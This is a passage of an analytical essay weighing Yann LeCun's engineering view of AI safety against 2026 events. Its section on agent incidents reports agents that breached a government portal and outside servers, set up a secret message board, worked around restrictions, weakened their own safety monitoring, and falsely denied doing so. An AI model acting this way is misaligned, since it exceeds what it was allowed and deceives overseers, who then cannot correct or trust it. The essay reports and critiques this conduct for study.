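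The earlier date is safer, because Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930. LeCun's house-cat threshold requires only a design, so by a similar standard people could have begun discussing the safety of jets that year. The first jet aircraft flew less than ten years later, in Germany in August 1939.

The later history supports him better. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and in 1954 two Comets broke up in the air. Investigators found that the pressurized cabin had suffered metal fatigue, which worsened with each climb and descent. Nobody could have discovered this weakness by studying Whittle's patent, because it was in the cabin rather than the engine and took many flights to develop. Engineers learned a great deal about safety only once they had working machines, as LeCun says.

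But the Comet is a poor example of safety without specific provisions. LeCun told Fridman that turbojet makers have no separate safety group because the whole design is about safety. The scientists who explained the Comet crashes, however, worked at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory independent of the manufacturer. They could draw on research into metal fatigue that began in the nineteenth century, when railway axles kept breaking. Some of the knowledge that made jets safe was older than the jet, and LeCun's critics hope that early work on AI safety will help later systems in the same way.

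The analogy also depends on people surviving the failures and learning from them. TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's interview saying that trial and error in aviation had killed thousands of passengers. But each crash killed a limited number of people, and the authorities could ground the remaining aircraft while investigators looked for the cause. A Comet also could not change its behavior because it was being tested. Byrnes worries about a machine that acts kindly as a means to an end and stops when its situation changes. A good test result would be weak evidence that such a machine was safe.

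### Whether people would get a second chance

LeCun also has reasons for expecting AI failures to be limited. He expects no sudden leap, and he told Fridman that many groups would make progress and that news of any breakthrough would spread fast. He recalled that others had reproduced AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, within three months. In his view, no single system would get far ahead, so if one went rogue, people could stop it with well-behaved ones, which he called "my smart AI police". Likewise, a system built to spread propaganda would have to get past each person's own AI assistant, which would be at least as smart and would treat the message as spam.

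Fridman brought up nuclear weapons, where it mattered who got there first. LeCun replied that AI would have no such moment. If he is right about the pace, a first failure would probably involve a system that others could match. But the AI police also need guardrails that work. If every developer copies the same successful design, they will copy its faults too, and the police may make the same mistake as the machine they are meant to stop. LeCun's defence therefore needs both slow progress and systems that differ enough to fail in different ways.

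In the comments on his *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes accepted part of the case for correcting machines as they go. He wrote that a machine that keeps learning does not stay in unfamiliar territory, because whatever it does becomes part of its experience. He made exceptions for irreversible actions and for situations that the machine deliberately avoids exploring. LeCun's method suits ordinary mistakes, and it should work well on machines with the abilities of a cat, which can do little that is irreversible. But a guardrail that works at that level has only been tested against plans a cat could make. Each increase in ability gives the machine new ways around the guardrail, so engineers would need to increase ability in small steps and retest the guardrails after each one.

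## 2026: AMI Labs and the agent incidents test the answer

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to build the kind of machine he had been describing since 2022. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in November that he was leaving. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), is based in Paris. LeCun is executive chairman, and Fortune (2025) reported that he chose Alexandre LeBrun, founder of the French health technology firm Nabla, as chief executive.

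In March 2026 AMI raised $1.03 billion. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money and listed Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office among the investors. LeCun had long said that engineers would make AI safe as they built it, and he was now responsible for doing that at AMI.

### What AMI has published

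AMI's models use the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which applies the approach of the earlier image model I-JEPA to predicting what will happen next. In March LeCun said AMI already had prototypes with enough common sense to flag a video as impossible if it shows a thrown ball turning into a cube. He also called such systems "safer and, in a way, more controllable", in remarks published by EDB, Singapore's economic development agency. Spotting an impossible event tests the world model, but it does not show whether a machine would respect a guardrail.

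The company's clearest result came in October. In *H-JEPA* (2026), LeCun, his doctoral student Wancong Zhang and three colleagues stacked several world models. Each level predicts further ahead than the one below and passes subgoals down to it. This is progress on how a machine could divide a task into subgoals, a question LeCun's 2022 paper had left open. With three levels, the success rate on a simulated maze task rose from 18% to 73%, according to French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026).

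The largest model of this type comes from LeCun's old laboratory at Meta. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained world models of up to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. Prediction errors fell predictably as training used more computing power, and larger models were better at grasping, lifting and moving objects. Only models with at least two billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed after picking something up. The paper lists Meta and three Canadian research institutions as affiliations, although French Tech Journal counts it as AMI's work. One of the paper's senior authors, Mahmoud Assran, joined AMI in October.

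RoboJEPA also shows how little of LeCun's safety proposal researchers have built so far. The user supplies a picture of the desired result, and the planner looks for the actions a that minimize

‖ẑ(a) − z_goal‖

where ẑ(a) is the predicted description of the scene after those actions and z_goal is the description of the picture. This measures only how close the final scene comes to the goal. If the arm hits someone's hand on the way, that costs nothing as long as the final scene matches. In LeCun's terms, the robot has a task objective but no guardrail.

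AMI Labs promises on its website that its systems will be "controllable and safe" and will plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails". It wants to sell them for uses such as healthcare and industrial process control, where failures can hurt people. But AMI does not appear to have published any test of guardrails on a capable system.

Work on smaller robot systems suggests that such tests will matter. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) combines a JEPA world model with a separate safety shield for each type of robot because the world model "does not provide a safety guarantee". *JEPA-Shield* (2026) similarly concludes that useful visual prediction and reliable constraint checking are different requirements. A robot may predict a scene well enough to pick up a cup and still misjudge how close its arm will come to a person.

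LeCun puts more weight on prediction. In Seoul in October, he asked how anyone could make sure a system would act safely if it could not predict the consequences of its actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He is probably right that prediction is necessary for safety, but these papers give reason to doubt that it is enough.

### The 2026 estimates

At an AI summit in India on 19 February, an interviewer asked LeCun whether people would create the smartest mind ever known within our lifetime. "Maybe in the lifetime of some people here, possibly not in mine", replied LeCun, who was 65. The summary above the transcript in dig.watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026) describes him as expecting this "gradually over decades", but "decades" is the summary's word. LeCun said progress would be continuous and superintelligent systems would not arrive within two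 years. He began to say that human-level AI was still very far off, then corrected himself: "We're getting close, right? We're seeing the end of the tunnel."

He was more precise at Brown University on 1 April, saying that at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, but would not have reached it. He added that the problem was almost certainly much harder than they thought, because it always had been over the previous 70 years.

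The timeline in these statements is not clearly longer than the one he gave in July 2025. He said then that researchers might get onto a good path in five years at the earliest, and that ten years was possible but more was likely. The Brown remark repeats the first part of that forecast. The India remark sounds longer, but someone who sees a real chance of human-level AI within ten years, and thinks it could also take much longer, can believe it may not come in his lifetime. The main change is that he now states the conditions first, which makes him harder to misquote. His earliest date has also moved from 2030, five years after July 2025, to 2031, five years after April 2026. That shift is too small to mean much with round numbers, but if he is still saying five years in 2028, the forecast will have slipped.

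Some forecasters expect human-level AI much sooner than LeCun does. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. Its forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. If LeCun's minimum is right, that is very unlikely.

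The researcher Ege Erdil is much closer to LeCun. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. But he also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. LeCun has given no comparable number, so it is unclear whether he thinks an early arrival is merely unlikely or not worth planning for.

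The forecasts are also about different things. AI research consists largely of code and mathematics, and LeCun exempts both from his criticism of LLMs. An AI system could therefore replace AI researchers before any robot could learn to load a dishwasher, and both he and the AI Futures Project would be partly right. But this would put his own estimate in doubt. He expects slow progress because researchers keep meeting obstacles nobody foresaw, but those researchers have been human. If LLMs did much of the research, they might help overcome the obstacles in world models too.

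### The year's agent incidents

In 2026 the leading AI companies disclosed cases in which their agents had done things nobody authorized. By mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In one, an agent breached an Australian government health insurance portal. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident unacceptable, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

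In July OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Korean news article *10억명 인류 멸망할 수도"…AI 에이전트 시대의 역습* (오 and 윤, 2026) seems to describe the same episode. It reports that during an internal security evaluation, agents set up a secret message board and ran unapproved commands on dozens of servers belonging to an outside platform.

Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, a model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

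On 1 October, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun had "zero concerns" about the incidents, which he called "totally preventable". "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do", he said. He blamed the sandboxes, closed environments that keep a program away from other systems, which he called "leaky and horribly designed". He thought that many AI laboratories lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity and that many people in AI safety had an agenda to push.

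LeCun took the same position in Seoul on 12 October. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had been warning that AI might escape control, and people in the industry were discussing whether to slow down, which he opposed. According to the Korean report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction and said that current systems were not smart enough to control humanity. He argued that progress would come gradually in many fields, so no superhuman AI could suddenly appear and dominate people. He also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

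At the same event, he conceded that carefully worded prompts can get LLMs past their restrictions and that fine-tuning alone can hardly prevent this, according to 金融界's Chinese report *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026). He expected objective-driven systems to do better. He said building them would not be easy, but engineers could solve the problem. He also thought AI might eventually favour defenders in cybersecurity, who usually have more resources than attackers and can share information more openly.

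### Whether ordinary engineering would have been enough

Anthropic's response gives LeCun some support. An agent without live internet access cannot interfere with a government website, and cutting off access is an ordinary precaution that needs no new theory of AI. Forlini also notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had named the laboratories' poor understanding of cybersecurity as a main reason AI might do great harm. The incidents also reflected badly on LLM agents, as LeCun would have predicted. At Brown, a month or more before most of OpenAI's cases, he had warned that letting systems act when they could not predict the results might be dangerous.

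But the agents pursued their tasks while ignoring or evading the limits that came with them, so they were not doing "exactly" what people had asked. On 20 October, after LeCun's interview, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that the company thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Better sandboxes would limit the damage from such behaviour but would not explain or remove it. They also help less after release, because an agent that manages someone's email or repairs a company's software needs access to the real account or code.

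*Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio named three conditions for serious harm: a system has a misaligned goal, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its environment lets it act. A good sandbox removes the third condition, which by Bengio's reasoning is enough to prevent the harm. But he worries that this gets harder as systems become more capable. If nobody solves alignment, he said, it is "almost certain" that some systems will be smart enough to get through the defences, perhaps by persuading a person to help. So even if LeCun's diagnosis of the 2026 incidents is right, it doesn't settle what will happen with more capable agents.

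"Preventable" can also mean either that each incident had a fixable cause or that a laboratory could prevent nearly all of them. Suppose a sandbox holds in 99.99% of runs and a laboratory does a million runs. About 100 agents will get out. Engineers could trace each escape to a flaw that somebody might have fixed, so each one was preventable in the first sense. To prevent nearly all of them, the laboratory would have to find the flaws before the agents did.

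The critics' best evidence is how AI companies handled security. LeCun had trusted the people who build advanced AI to make it safe, but he now says that some of the world's most successful AI companies neglected basic security. Isolating dangerous software was an old idea, and the companies had the money and motive to do it well. If they failed at that, it is harder to trust the builders of human-level AI to solve a more difficult problem without outside pressure. LeCun's comparison with jets depends on "proper safety standards", which somebody has to write and enforce before they are needed.

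His method of correcting machines as they go also requires people to notice mistakes quickly. The Australian breach happened in June, and the government did not hear of it until September. In July a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The police had marked the tip as spam, so the delay did little harm, but two months might be too long with a more capable agent.

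None of this tests LeCun's architecture, because the agents were LLMs, which he has always said lack guardrails in his sense. A working objective-driven machine might have stayed within the restrictions. The incidents bear more directly on his confidence in engineering practice, and count against it. However, the harm was small and the companies responded, as his account of gradual correction would predict.

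### Mathematics, software and the house cat

LeCun has come to accept that LLMs do more than retrieve existing knowledge in two fields. In February he said LLMs mostly retrieve information, but gave the impression of going beyond that in code and "maybe" in some mathematics. In Seoul he said without hedging that current AI reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development.

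The exception had become large. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner described how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated a program of about 535,000 lines into Rust in 11 days. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day because of an error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP. The question of whether the two classes differ is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem and had been open since the 1970s. In *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result the year's most important in computational complexity so far.

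LeCun can explain why these fields came first. In Seoul, according to Nam, he said that LLMs excel where sequences are predictable, as in coding and mathematics, and that most real-world information is much less predictable. In LeCun and Manyika, he also pointed out that a program can be run and a proof checked, so an LLM can practise on both without a person rating every answer. There is no comparable check for clearing a dinner table. On this view, the results of 2026 are weak evidence of how soon a machine will learn as a cat does. In February he still thought that no computer could handle the messiness of the physical world as well as a house cat.

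That may be correct, but it makes the house-cat threshold a poor warning sign, as Tegmark's 2023 objection suggested. The year's incidents happened on websites and servers, where an agent needs to be good with software but doesn't need to understand how objects fall. LeCun replied in Seoul that current systems are not smart enough to control humanity, but that is a separate judgement about their abilities, and the cat comparison does little to support it.

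LeCun also gave a reason to doubt that people will agree on any sign. He told the audience in India that nobody could design a test to settle whether machines were more intelligent than humans. He said that machines already surpass people at a growing number of narrow tasks, but that intelligence is not just a collection of skills, and the ability to learn new ones very quickly matters more. If he is right, a system may surpass most people at the work that matters for safety while researchers still argue about whether it has reached the level of a cat. He could add a second threshold for software, such as whether an agent can get through the security around it. OpenAI's agents had already done that in July, although LeCun would say that the security was bad.
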